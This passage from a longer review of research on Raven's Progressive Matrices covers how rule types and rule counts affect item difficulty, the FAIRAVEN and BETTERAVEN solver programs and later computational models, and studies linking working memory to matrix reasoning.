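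The catalogue's counting method partly explains the lack of simpler XOR items. In the first table's example row, the vertical line, the horizontal line and the V each follow a distribution of two. If each element makes one token, as the example suggests, the row has three tokens, whereas Barrett and colleagues would count one XOR relation.

A row also needs at least three elements before XOR is the only rule that fits. With two elements, {vertical, circle}, {vertical}, {circle} is a subtraction, and {vertical}, {circle}, {vertical, circle} is an addition. Both simpler rules fail only if every pair of panels shares an element that the remaining panel lacks. An item with fewer than three elements per row can therefore test XOR only if it switches between addition and subtraction from row to row. The error rates for distribution of two could describe one hard relation or three easier ones, depending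 on how the relations are counted.

There is some evidence that the distribution-of-two rule is hard in itself. Every student correctly described each of the other rules on at least some items, but not every student did so for this one. Carpenter and colleagues think it is more abstract and less familiar than the others.

A newer test separates the rules better. In *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023) tried out 48 new matrices on 767 people. They designed the wrong options to reveal which rules a person had applied. In an item with three rules, the eight options cover every combination of rules followed and broken, so someone who misses one rule still gets credit for the other two.

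*Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* gives an average score out of 100 for each rule. In the terms used here, the scores were:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant | 92 |
| Addition | 82 |
| Subtraction | 78 |
| Consistent union | 78 |
| Progression | 77 |
| AND | 63 |
| XOR | 62 |

Someone who guesses on a three-rule item gets each rule right half the time, so 62 is a worse result than it looks.

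Consistent union, which joins three panels, was about as easy as progression and much easier than AND and XOR, which join two, so these scores do not follow the panel count. Halford and colleagues' method of splitting relations into pairs does better, because it predicts that consistent union can be easier than XOR, but it does not explain why AND was so much harder than addition. Addition may be easier because a solver can copy everything from both panels, while AND and XOR require checking whether the panels share each element. The scores average over items with different figures and rule combinations, so they don't completely isolate the relations.

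### How much the number of rules explains

In the first experiment, the number of tokens explained 57% of the variation in error rates among the 32 items that fit the catalogue. This is a large share for a measure that treats all rules as equal. Counting constants as well reduced the share to 45%.

However, some of that 57% is probably due to the kind of rule, because items with different rules also tended to differ in their number of tokens. In the first experiment, progression occurred alone in eight items and with another rule in only one, while distribution of two always came with three or more tokens.

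Distribution of three is the only rule that appears once, twice and three times, so it allows a comparison within one rule. With a second token, the error rate stayed at 29% in the first experiment and fell slightly in the second, from 25% to 21%. With a third, it rose to 66% in the first experiment and 77% in the second. If each extra token added a similar amount of difficulty, the second should also have raised the error rate.

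Some students overlooked a rule. On items with two or three distribution-of-three rules, students failed to mention at least one relevant attribute in 59% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right answers, so a student who didn't mention an attribute may still have noticed it. After allowing for this, Carpenter and colleagues estimate that incomplete analysis may account for about half of the errors on these items.

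### Finding which figures belong together

Problems with more rules usually have more figures, and the solver has to work out which figures in different panels follow the same rule. Carpenter and colleagues call this correspondence finding. If one panel contains a shaded square and the next contains a shaded triangle and an unshaded square, the shaded square could correspond to either. The solver has to choose before looking for a rule, and a wrong choice can prevent them from finding it.

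Their main example is an adaptation of item 28 of Set II, with lines, curves and rectangles in varying numbers and directions. A row of this kind might look like this:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal figures | one line | two curves | three rectangles |
| Vertical figures | two rectangles | three lines | one curve |

Grouping the figures by direction solves the puzzle. Across the row, the horizontal figures are lines in one cell, curves in another and rectangles in the third, in groups of one, two and three. The same is true of the vertical figures. Every rule in the item is a distribution of three, which students handled fairly well elsewhere. The hard part is giving up on matching figures by name, which is where most people would start. The lines go from one horizontal to three vertical and then disappear, and the curves and rectangles are just as irregular.

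Students' recordings suggest that this was a common problem. On items with such misleading or ambiguous cues, 74% of the errors came with signs that the student had matched the wrong figures or could not match them at all. Some said they saw no pattern, even after a long search. Carpenter and colleagues give no equivalent figure for correct answers, so it is unclear how often students made the same false start and recovered.

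Some or all of the items in the last four rows of the error table have these misleading cues, including those with three distributions of three. The jump in errors from two tokens to three may therefore be due to confusing figures as much as to the extra rule.

A later analysis, *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025), separates the two influences. It examines four-by-four matrices that 633 people from German schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted had attempted. Franzis Preckel, who designed the matrices, had varied both the rules and how the figures were drawn. In some items the figures overlapped or merged into one.

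The analysis compared two models on 18 of the items. One model adds a fixed amount of difficulty for each rule and each feature of the drawing. The other multiplies the probabilities of handling each part correctly, on the theory that one failure makes the whole answer wrong. The additive model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the actual difficulties, and the multiplicative model's at 0.70. Part of the gap may come from the fitting methods, since the multiplicative estimates changed greatly between versions. In the additive model, overlapping and merged figures added more difficulty than any rule, so a theory based only on relations would miss much of what made these items hard.

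The participants had also studied all the rules in a practice booklet beforehand. Under those conditions, the four-panel version of consistent union was one of the rules that added least to difficulty. The hardest rules were one similar to AND that keeps only the elements found in all three earlier panels, and a form of progression in which the steps can grow. This fits the idea that consistent union is hard mainly for people who do not yet know to look for it.

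### What students looked at and talked about

Students usually found rules one at a time. They stated rules separately in 33 observations and stated two together in only four. In items with two distribution-of-three rules, they stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. In items with three such rules, about 24 seconds passed between rules, so each rule took longer to find when more attributes varied.

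The students' eye movements show the same step-by-step work. Carpenter and colleagues counted a row scan whenever a student looked at all three panels of a row without looking elsewhere, and they counted column and diagonal scans the same way. They counted a pairwise scan whenever a student looked back and forth between two panels for at least three gazes.

| Distributions of three in the item | Row scans | Pairwise scans |
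|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 16.2 |

Students made more pairwise scans as the number of rules in an item increased, but the scans did not get longer. They seem to have dealt with complicated items by making more comparisons, each about as simple as before. The rules in these items were all distributions of three, which supposedly require considering three panels at once, yet students still spent much of their time comparing two. However, eye movements cannot show how many panels someone is holding in mind. The averages also come only from correct solutions by six of the better students, and only five of those solutions were to items with three rule tokens.

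### Describing a change or listing values

For 21 of the 34 items in the first experiment, some students described a change from panel to panel while others listed the values in the row. For the turning arrow, a student might say "it rotates 120 degrees clockwise" or list "twelve, four and eight o'clock". Carpenter and colleagues classified 156 responses as changes and 90 as lists. The error rate was 31% when students described a change and 53% when they listed values.

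A solver who knows one value and how it changes across the row can work out the other two, and can usually apply the same change to the next row. A list of the values gives the solver more to remember and doesn't specify their order.

It is less clear that describing a change caused students to succeed. The highest scorers described 3.6 changes for every list, while the lowest scorers described about as many changes as lists, so the difference in errors may partly reflect which students gave each kind of description. Carpenter and colleagues also counted any description with elements of both as a change, which could have moved some fuller explanations into the more successful group. Still, where a row allowed both readings, better solvers tended to choose the one that links each panel to the next over the one that requires all three values, so the number of panels a relation joins depends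 partly on how the solver describes it.

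## Two computer programs that solve the test like a median and a top student

Researchers have been writing programs to solve matrix puzzles since the 1960s. Some wanted to explain how people think, and others only wanted to solve the puzzles, as Yang and Kunda (2023) note in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. Carpenter and colleagues, who wanted to explain how people think, used their recordings of students to write FAIRAVEN, which scores like the median student, and BETTERAVEN, which scores like the best. The differences between the two programs are a detailed proposal about what separates an average student from a top one.

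### How FAIRAVEN solves a puzzle

FAIRAVEN consists of 121 if-then instructions called productions. When the facts in the program's working memory meet a production's conditions, the production adds or changes facts there, which can trigger other productions. About half of the productions process the figures, 40% look for rules, and the rest produce an answer.

FAIRAVEN cannot process images, so Carpenter and colleagues asked a separate group of people to describe each panel on its own, without trying to solve the puzzle, and used the most common descriptions as input. For the sample puzzle in the first section, the program would receive the first panel as a diamond and a line, with "vertical" and "dark" listed as attributes of the line.

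The program goes over the row several times and reads a little more each time.

| Pass over the top row | Information read | Rule formed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | names of the figures | a line in every panel; diamond, square and triangle follow a distribution of three |
| 2 | texture of the lines | dark, striped and clear follow a distribution of three |
| 3 | direction of the lines | vertical throughout |
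| 4 | nothing new | none |

On each pass, FAIRAVEN first pairs figures that have the same name, such as the line in the first panel and the line in the second. It then pairs whatever is left over, in this case the diamond and the square. After doing the same for the second and third panels, it records whether the paired figures are the same or different. Each rule has its own pattern of similarities and differences that triggers it. For example, three different shapes trigger a distribution of three, and one, two and three circles trigger a progression.

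The program then analyses the middle row and matches its rules to those of the top row. The lines are vertical in one row and horizontal in the other, so it replaces the direction with a variable, and the rule becomes that all lines in a row have the same direction. The first two panels of the bottom row contain a triangle with a striped oblique line and a diamond with a clear one, so the rules give a square with a dark oblique line for the third.

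FAIRAVEN looks at the options only after generating this answer. In the stand-in puzzle that Carpenter and colleagues drew, three of the eight options contain a square and a line. From those three, the program picks the one whose line is dark and oblique. The better students also tended to work out the answer first, while weaker students sometimes looked at the options before finding the rules, especially on hard items.

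### What FAIRAVEN gets wrong

FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems in the first experiment, the same number as the median student. It also tended to fail the problems that more students failed, with a correlation of 0.67. But its results were more extreme than those of six students who scored near the median. They failed 17% of the easier problems and 70% of the harder ones, while FAIRAVEN failed none of the easier problems and 90% of the harder ones.

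One of the program's four main weaknesses is that it has no rule for distribution of two, the catalogue's version of XOR. Carpenter and colleagues left this rule out because the program could not match the figures in problems that use it and because median students often failed those problems.

The matching fails because FAIRAVEN always pairs every figure with another. Suppose a row contains {circle, cross}, {cross, star} and {circle, star}. The program would match the crosses in the first two panels and then pair the leftover circle with the star. But the circle has no counterpart in the second panel, and the rule depends on that absence.

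FAIRAVEN also cannot backtrack. If figures with the same name follow different rules, its first matches are wrong and it has no record of the choice to return to. For this reason, it would probably fail the earlier puzzle with lines, curves and rectangles.

Finally, the program pursues every possible rule at once. This does no harm in easy problems, but with three or four rule tokens it has to keep track of too many unfinished rules.

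### What BETTERAVEN adds

BETTERAVEN keeps most of FAIRAVEN and adds a goal monitor, a set of 15 productions that controls the order of the work. The monitor starts with the goal of solving the problem and breaks this into the smaller goals of finding all the rules in the top row, scanning the row, comparing neighbouring panels, and recording what is the same or different. It also tracks which goals the program has met. If a rule doesn't explain the row, the program can withdraw the rule, the choice of attribute or the matching of figures, and try another.

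BETTERAVEN can also match a figure with nothing. In the example above, it can leave the circle without a partner in the second panel, which lets it use a distribution-of-two rule.

It works on one rule at a time. When several rules could apply, it tries them in this order:

1. constant in a row
2. progression
3. distribution of three
4. addition or subtraction
5. distribution of two

Trying rules in order keeps two rules from accounting for the same figures. It also makes less obvious patterns easier to find. In one problem, both the program and the students found a distribution of two more easily once an addition rule had accounted for the other figures.

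The program needed a fixed order, but not this particular one. Carpenter and colleagues based parts of the order on evidence, such as students' tendency to find progressions before distributions of two, and on the number of figures a rule explains. The order is not a ranking of difficulty. It also doesn't follow the number of panels each relation joins, since distribution of three comes before addition.

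BETTERAVEN solved 32 of the 34 problems and failed only the two that fit none of the catalogue's rules. The best student also made two errors. In the second experiment, Carpenter and colleagues compared the program's rules with those named by the 12 students who scored at or above the median. For 52 of 59 attributes, the program used the rule that these students named most often. But the students gave no rule or an incomplete one in 37% of cases, so the most common answer sometimes came from only a few people.

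BETTERAVEN's timing matches the students' less well. The program takes about 23 processing cycles to find each additional rule, whether the problem has two rules or three. Students took about 10 seconds per rule with two rules and 24 seconds with three. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the program manages its goals more efficiently than people do.

### Removing parts of BETTERAVEN

To find out which additions mattered, Carpenter and colleagues disabled parts of BETTERAVEN, which they called lesioning the program. In one version they deleted the distribution-of-two rule. In three others they limited working memory, so that any rules beyond the third, fourth or fifth displaced some of the remaining goals. The version limited to three rules could answer a four-rule problem using only three of the rules, much as a student might overlook one.

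| Program | Problems solved out of 34 |
|---|---|
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| BETTERAVEN, room for five rules | 28 |
| BETTERAVEN, room for four rules | 24 |
| BETTERAVEN, room for three rules | 21 |
| BETTERAVEN without distribution of two | 23 |
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |

With a single rule deleted, BETTERAVEN solved nine fewer problems and lost its whole advantage over FAIRAVEN, even though it still had the goal monitor. Goal management also matters, because BETTERAVEN solved 4, 8 or 11 fewer problems when its memory was limited. Each of the nine problems contains several rule tokens, so solving them may require both the missing rule and good goal management. Carpenter and colleagues did not test FAIRAVEN with the missing rule added, and they could not remove BETTERAVEN's ability to match a figure with nothing without disabling the program entirely.

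Three of the nine problems are surprising because BETTERAVEN needed its distribution-of-two rule to solve them, but the catalogue lists other relations: a progression and a distribution of three for item 26, distributions of three for item 29, and addition and subtraction for item 33. The catalogue records how the best students described the items, so the program solved some of the hardest items differently from those students. A correct answer, from a program or a person, does not show which relation the solver used.

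### Recognising rules or discovering them

Both programs start with a list of rules and only have to recognise which ones apply, but a person taking the test gets no such list. In *A Neural Model of Rule Generation in Inductive Reasoning*, Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2011) object that such programs should explain how people get from examples to a rule, but leave that process out.

They connect this to a dilemma that Earl Hunt raised in the 1970s. If people solve the test by applying rules they already know, then it measures crystallized intelligence, like a vocabulary test. But psychologists use it to measure fluid intelligence, and its scores correlate strongly with other measures of it.

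Carpenter and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that every student correctly described each rule on at least some problems, except for distribution of two, so the students differed mainly in whether they could recognise a familiar rule among many changing figures. The researchers accept that people do differ in whether they know distribution of two, so they gave that rule only to BETTERAVEN. They also concede that BETTERAVEN cannot invent new abstract rules and falls far short of people in this respect.

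This is a reasonable explanation of why some students score higher than others, but it does not explain how anyone finds a rule. A student who describes a rule correctly after solving an item may have known it beforehand or worked it out on the spot. The exception is also large, since BETTERAVEN solved nine fewer problems without the distribution of two rule.

The hand-coded descriptions raise a similar problem. Carpenter and colleagues argue that people's scores don't differ because some see the figures better than others, since scores on Raven's test correlate highly with scores on non-visual tests such as verbal analogies and completing series of letters and numbers. Their students saw the squares and lines easily but had trouble deciding which ones belonged together. The programs also have to decide this, but a description can make it easier. If someone has already described a drawing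 as "a square and a cross", the program doesn't have to consider other ways of dividing up the same lines.

Rasmussen and Eliasmith built a model that generates rules from examples. It represents each panel as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes attributes such as "three" and "circle". For two neighbouring panels A and B, it calculates a transformation that turns A into B, and then averages the transformations over all such pairs:

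T = (1/n) Σ A′ᵢ ⊛ Bᵢ

Here n is the number of pairs, A′ is an approximate inverse of A, and ⊛ is circular convolution, an operation that combines two vectors into one of the same length. Suppose one row shows one, two and three circles, and the next shows one, two and three squares. The pairs in the first row give something like "one more circle", and those in the second give something like "one more square". Averaging them strengthens the shared part, "one more", and weakens the parts specific to each shape.

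The model fills the blank by applying T to the panel beside it and picking the option most similar to the result. Rasmussen and Eliasmith also applied a rule learned this way to a panel of four squares. The best match was five squares, although the puzzle's examples contained neither four squares nor five. The model can store rules it has generated and use them to clean up later ones, so it can draw on past experience without needing a ready-made library of rules.

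This improves on recognising rules from a list, but the worked example is a progression, the simplest case. The calculation Rasmussen and Eliasmith describe predicts a panel from the one beside it, while OR and XOR need the first two panels of the row. They say the model can also generate rules like distribution of three, but they do not show how. People still have to supply the encoded panels, and an ordinary program decides when the model has found enough rules.

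### Starting from drawings

*Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) addresses the other half of the objection with a model that starts from drawings of the items in Raven's Standard form. Lovett and Forbus still had to separate each drawing into objects by hand, but the model works out the relations between those objects and can divide or regroup them. It has no built-in definition of a square and sorts shapes into types by comparing them within each puzzle.

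The model compares panels by analogy, aligning objects that play the same role. If one panel has a circle inside a square and another has a star inside a triangle, the circle corresponds to the star because both are inside another shape. The model uses the same method at several stages:

1. It compares the panels in the top row and describes how they vary.
2. It does the same for the middle row.
3. It compares the two descriptions. If they do not match well enough, it tries another type of description.
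4. It applies the shared pattern to the bottom row to infer the missing panel, and picks the closest option.
5. If it cannot infer the panel, it puts each option in the blank and picks the one that makes the bottom row most like the others.

The model uses four types of description. It can describe changes between panels or list what the row contains, and in either case it can treat each panel as a whole or its objects separately. A growing number of circles suits a description of changes, while a diamond, a square and a triangle in varying order suit a list. These types are more general than the 1990 rules, but they are still built in. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010) presented an earlier version of the model, which Rasmussen and Eliasmith had already criticised for relying on rules defined by its designers. Lovett and Forbus suggest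 that people may learn new ways of describing differences during the test.

The model can also regroup the lines in a figure into different objects. Suppose one panel contains a square with an X inside it and the next contains an hourglass made of straight lines. No whole shape in one panel matches a shape in the other, but if the model breaks the figures into edges, it finds that the hourglass consists of the X and the top and bottom of the square. The first panel is then an hourglass plus two vertical lines. Hand-coded descriptions could hide this step by listing an hourglass from the start.

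The model solved 56 of the 60 items, which would put it at the 75th percentile of American adults by 1993 norms. Lovett and Forbus also gave the 36 items in sets C to E to 42 university students. After excluding two very low scorers, they found an average of 30, equivalent to about 54 on the full test. The model's score is not directly comparable with BETTERAVEN's score on the Advanced form, because that form has more items that require searching for less obvious features.

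The four items the model missed were among the five hardest for the students. Two depend on features such as the number of edges or whether they are curved. In another, the model did not detect that the edges needed regrouping. Lovett and Forbus counted the remaining item as a failure without running it, because it requires subtracting the number of loops inside a shape from the number outside, which the model cannot do.

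### What the drawings show about difficulty

Lovett and Forbus disabled the model's operations one at a time and noted which items it could no longer solve. They then checked whether people found those items harder, using 31 three-by-three puzzles that the model had solved. Four features together accounted for 67% of the variation in difficulty:

- The solver has to compare the first and last panels of a row as well as the neighbouring ones.
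- The solver has to regroup the figures in a way that prevents them from inferring the missing panel directly.
- The pattern of changes involves more than two objects or groups.
- The solver has to consider objects separately from the panels they appear in.

The percentage is probably somewhat too high, because Lovett and Forbus first tried a different set of features, which accounted for 48%, and then revised that set twice using the same 31 items. Only two of the items involved the most demanding kind of regrouping, as in the hourglass example.

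Still, the first feature is directly relevant to the panel count. The model needs the extra comparison for rows such as additions and distributions of two, in which a figure in the first panel can be missing from the second and return in the third. It can handle a distribution of three with a list, and the students also found this rule easy. Most of set D uses it, and on average more than 90% of the students solved each item in the set except the last two. Consistent union joins three panels, so it should be the hardest relation if the panel count is right. But set D has many such items in a row, so practice may have made them easier.

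The third feature can be reconciled with the earlier finding that students made fewer errors when they described changes than when they listed values, because Carpenter and colleagues compared different descriptions of the same items, while Lovett and Forbus compared different items. Describing changes may work better when both approaches are possible, but still become harder as more objects change.

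An item can be hard for reasons other than its rules. The model solves the last item of set C with its default method, yet people find it one of the hardest in the test. In a similar puzzle that Lovett and Forbus drew, a figure gets longer along each row and overlaps another figure only in the missing panel, so the correct option contains an overlap that appears nowhere in the grid. The model does not predict the overlap, but it still picks the option closest to its prediction. People may reject that option because it looks unlike everything else, even if they have found the right rule.

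## Does working memory explain who scores high?

BETTERAVEN outscored FAIRAVEN partly because it had a goal monitor to keep track of its work, and Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the best students have a similar advantage. Students make more errors on items with more rule tokens. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this mainly to having to manage more goals in working memory, rather than to difficulty finding the extra rules. For example, someone who has worked out the rule for shape has to remember it, and remember that this part is done, while working on texture.

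Raven's test requires people both to find rules and to keep track of them, so the scores cannot show whether working memory explains why some people do better. Carpenter and colleagues therefore looked for a task that requires a lot of goal management but little rule-finding.

### The Tower of Hanoi

They chose the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

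One strategy is to reason backwards from the largest disk. With three disks, the large one has to reach the target peg, so the other two must first go to the spare peg. To get the medium disk there, the player must first move the small disk to the target peg. The player can make this move at once, but has to remember the goals that led to it. A tower of N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 127 for seven.

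The demand on memory varies from move to move. In a four-disk puzzle, the player sets new goals before moves 1, 5, 9 and 13. The other moves only carry out goals the player has already set.

Carpenter and colleagues gave 45 students Raven's Advanced form, taught them this strategy with plenty of practice, and then had them solve towers of increasing size. If a student made a move that didn't fit the strategy, the computer sounded a tone and the student had to undo it. The errors therefore measured how often students lost track of a plan they already knew.

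Errors on the two tasks correlated at 0.77, nearly as high as the usual correlation when the same people take Raven's test twice. Among the 34 students who scored 20 or more on Raven's test, the correlation was 0.57. Some drop is normal when a sample covers a narrower range of ability.

Students at all levels of Raven score made few errors on moves that required no new goals. Errors became more common as the number of new goals rose, especially among students with lower scores. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that both tasks depend on setting goals and holding them in working memory. Since the students already knew the strategy, differences in discovering it could not explain the correlation.

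The pattern of errors is good evidence that managing goals makes the Tower of Hanoi hard. It is weaker evidence about Raven's test, because the two tasks could correlate for other reasons. For example, students who do well on Raven's test may also be better at learning an unfamiliar procedure. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy requires some abstraction, because the player has to recognise the same smaller tower in many arrangements. They also didn't measure working memory separately.

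### Does the link get stronger with more rules?

Later researchers measured working memory directly, often with complex span tasks. In one such task, a person alternates between checking whether a sum is correct and seeing a word to remember, then tries to recall all the words. The sums make it hard to rehearse the words. A 2005 review by Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, cited in Lösche's *The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning* (2016), put the average correlation between working memory and intelligence at about 0.50.

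If working memory is linked to Raven's scores because people have to keep the rules in mind, the link should be weak on items with one rule, which almost anyone can hold, and stronger on items with three or four. *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations* (Smolen and Chuderski, 2015) describes several attempts to test this prediction.

In the best-known study, Unsworth and Engle (2005) sorted the items of Raven's test into four groups by difficulty and correlated scores on each group with scores on a complex span task. The correlation was about the same in the three easier groups. The number of rules in an item also did not explain how strongly it correlated with working memory. Unsworth and Engle attributed the link to the control of attention, which helps people pursue a goal and ignore distractions, rather than to differences in how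 many goals or partial results people can hold.

Wiley and colleagues (2011) also found no stronger link with working memory on items that were harder or had more rule tokens. But Little and colleagues found that the link grew slightly stronger with difficulty. They argued that earlier studies had missed this increase because of measurement error and low overall correlations.

Smolen and Chuderski argue that none of these results can settle the question. If nearly everyone solves an item, or nearly everyone fails it, scores on it barely vary, so they cannot correlate strongly with anything.

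The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that success on an item depends on an ability that correlates at ρ with working memory, and that both are normally distributed. If a proportion p of people solve the item, the correlation between working memory and right-or-wrong answers is

r = ρ × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that separates those who solve the item from those who fail it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. If ρ is 0.40 for every item, the observed correlations are:

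| People who solve the item | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.19 |

Working memory is equally important for all five items, but the observed correlation rises and then falls. A study would find an increase if most of its items were easy and a decrease if most were hard. Between 80% and 20% the correlation hardly changes, so a study could easily miss the change. Smolen and Chuderski found the predicted rise and fall when they gave Raven's test and two kinds of working memory task to a large sample.

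Unsworth and Engle's result therefore does not rule out that high scorers can hold more rules. A fairer test would compare items with equal failure rates but different numbers of tokens. These studies also counted the rules in an item but not how many panels each rule joins, so they cannot show whether a consistent union needs more working memory than a progression.

### New combinations of rules or repeated ones

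Wiley and colleagues suspected that the novelty of an item's rules mattered more than their number. They identified the items in Raven's test that needed a rule, or a combination of rules, that had not appeared before. Success on these items correlated more strongly with working memory than success on the others did. They proposed that rules that worked on earlier items interfere with solving new ones, and that people with high working memory capacity are better at setting the earlier rules aside. For example, a test-taker who has just solved several items with progressions might face this interference on an item that combines a progression with a consistent union.

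This would mean that working memory helps people discover rules. But Wiley and colleagues used Raven's items in their original form and order, so the items with new combinations also differed from the others in their figures, rules and place in the test. Any of these differences could have affected the correlations.

Harrison, Shipstead and Engle (2015), in *Why is working memory capacity related to matrix reasoning tasks?*, controlled for some of these differences by manipulating novelty. As Lösche describes their design, they showed, back to back, pairs of similar items with the same rules. The first item required a new combination of rules and the second repeated it, so the items they compared differed only in their order.

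In contrast to Wiley and colleagues' result, working memory had a stronger link with repeated combinations than with new ones. Harrison and colleagues suggest that people with high working memory capacity are better at recalling the solution to an earlier item and reusing it. Working memory would then help keep rules available from one item to the next, which is different from holding several rules at once within an item.

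Harrison and colleagues' design is stronger because the novelty of an item did not depend on where Raven had placed each rule. However, the two studies may have measured different things. In Harrison and colleagues' pairs, a repeated combination came immediately after the original, when the solution was still fresh. In Raven's order, other items can come in between, giving people time to forget the solution and more old rules to set aside. Working memory could help in both situations, but neither study shows which situation matters more when people take the test normally.

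If people reuse earlier solutions, they should also change how they work as the test goes on, and some should change more than others. Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, tracked 300 people's eye movements during a matrix test that does not get steadily harder, which made it easier to separate the effects of practice and difficulty. People differed more in how their behaviour changed during the test than in how it changed with difficulty. This fits the idea that some people learn more than others from earlier items, although eye movements cannot show which rules they learned.

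### Teaching people the rules first

Lösche tried to separate finding the rules from keeping track of them by teaching people the rules before the test. If working memory mainly helps people find rules, it should predict scores less well once people know the rules. If it mainly helps them keep track of rules, it should still predict scores, and might do so even better because differences in finding the rules would no longer affect scores.

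About 1,400 German pupils, with an average age of around 12, took part in the first three experiments, which Lösche ran with Wiley and Hasselhorn. Half watched a standard introduction to the test. The others watched a video that taught five rules under simple names: "always the same", "progress", "one of each" (consistent union), "plus" and "minus". All the pupils then took 26 items from Set II.

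Lösche left out distribution of two (XOR), along with the items that the five rules could not solve in a simple way. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about distribution of two, the rule that students in Carpenter and colleagues' study knew least well.

In the working memory tests, the pupils repeated lists of digits backwards and remembered black-and-white patterns after rotating them in their heads. In a later experiment, university students took one block of 14 items, learned the rules, and then took another. Their only working memory test was repeating digits backwards.

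| Experiment | People | Correct without rules | Correct with rules | Link with working memory without rules | Link with working memory with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 644 pupils | 37% | 46% | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 366 pupils | 39% | 41% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 393 pupils | 25% | 34% | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Later experiment | 105 students | 65% | 71% | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Pupils who learned the rules solved about 2.3 more items in the first and third experiments. The difference in the second was too small to be statistically reliable, but the two groups happened to differ in working memory. When Lösche compared pupils with similar working memory scores, those who had learned the rules solved about 1.5 more items.

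The link with working memory remained in all four experiments, so it cannot come entirely from differences in finding the rules. It is less clear whether teaching the rules strengthens the link, because the correlation rose clearly in the first and third experiments but not in the second and fourth. Lösche suggests that cramped rooms and a frustrating task before the matrices may have affected the second experiment. The fourth used only one memory test, and its students had a narrower range of ability. These explanations are reasonable, but Lösche also accepts that the fourth experiment's result casts doubt on the earlier increase.

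The measured correlation also depends heavily on which memory tests are used. In the second experiment, Lösche estimated it with a statistical model that allowed for measurement error. Among pupils who had not learned the rules, the estimate was 0.91 when working memory was measured with backward digit span and the rotated patterns, but 0.61 when it was measured with forward and backward digit span. A correlation of 0.91 would make working memory and performance on Raven's test almost the same thing, while 0.61 would leave more than half of the variation in performance unexplained.

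### Did teaching remove the need for discovery?

Lösche's reasoning also predicts that Raven scores should correlate less with tests of rule discovery once people know the Raven rules. The second experiment included such a test, in which one of 12 circles turned blue at a time and pupils had to predict the next. Good performance on this test correlated with Raven scores at 0.57 whether or not pupils had learned the Raven rules. In the later experiment, the correlations between Raven scores and figure analogies, letter sets and number series, which all require people to find a pattern, were also about the same whether or not people knew the rules.

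One explanation is that these tests measure more than discovery. The circle test correlated at least as strongly with working memory as with Raven scores. Another explanation is that people still had to discover something after learning the rules. A pupil who knows "one of each" still has to notice that it applies to the horizontal figures in one item and to the shading in another. Many of Carpenter and colleagues' students went wrong at this step, which is called correspondence finding.

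The pupils may also have learned less than Lösche intended. In the third experiment, those who had watched the rules video recalled only 2.8 of the five rules on average, and about a fifth recalled none. Those who recalled none scored almost the same as pupils who had not learned the rules. Those who recalled more tended to score higher, even after Lösche allowed for differences in working memory, though this reduced the correlation from 0.40 to 0.23.

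Lösche doubts that the video taught entirely new ideas, since most 12-year-olds already understand addition and gradual change. It may instead have brought familiar ideas to mind when the pupils needed them. If so, some low scorers fail items because they don't think to use a rule they already know.

### A change of strategy

Knowing the rules may also change how people use working memory. In a fourth experiment, Lösche and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 47 American university students. Those who had learned the rules solved 63% of the items, compared with 53% for the others. They also spent 52% of their solving time on the grid before first looking at the options, compared with 44% for the others, and switched between the grid and the options less often.

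This pattern suggests a strategy that psychologists call constructive matching, in which people work out the missing panel first and then look for it among the options, as FAIRAVEN does. They have to hold the shape, texture and direction in mind until the whole panel is complete, whereas someone who compares the options early can use them as reminders of what might belong in the blank. Teaching the rules could therefore strengthen the link with working memory by encouraging a more demanding strategy, even if the task still involved discovery.

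There is good evidence that constructing the answer before looking at the options improves scores. *The Development of Relational Reasoning* cites experiments in which adults did better after researchers recommended this strategy and hid the options at first. It also reports that people of all ages who constructed the answer, including young children, tended to do better.

It is less certain that the strategy explains the link with working memory. Among the earlier studies von Gugelberg reviews, some found that strategy accounts for part of the link or changes its strength, while another found neither. In her own data, people with higher reasoning scores consistently showed signs of constructive matching. Working memory, measured by asking people to repeat sequences of highlighted squares, mattered only in combination with certain other factors, such as reasoning ability.

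Teaching the rules did not remove the advantage of a good working memory. In their first four experiments, Lösche and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much people with high and low working memory scores gained from learning the rules. If anything, those with high scores gained slightly more.

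## Do all the items measure one ability?

A score on Raven's test is the number of items answered correctly, whether they contain progressions, additions or distributions of two. Counting them all equally makes most sense if they draw on one ability and differ only in how much of it they require. Researchers could then also put the relations on a single scale of difficulty and ask whether the number of panels explains their order. But if different relations draw on partly different abilities, XOR could be much harder than consistent union for some people and no harder for others.

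### Maps of test scores

Maps of the correlations between ability tests are the best-known evidence that Raven's test measures something very general. In *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (1987), edited by Ronning, Glover and colleagues, Shoben and Ross explain the method behind these maps, multidimensional scaling. A program takes a table of how similar each pair of things is, places the things as points with similar ones close together, and measures how badly the distances fit the table. When Roger Shepard used people's judgments of how similar colours look, the program arranged the colours in a circle, with red and violet as neighbours even though their wavelengths are the furthest apart.

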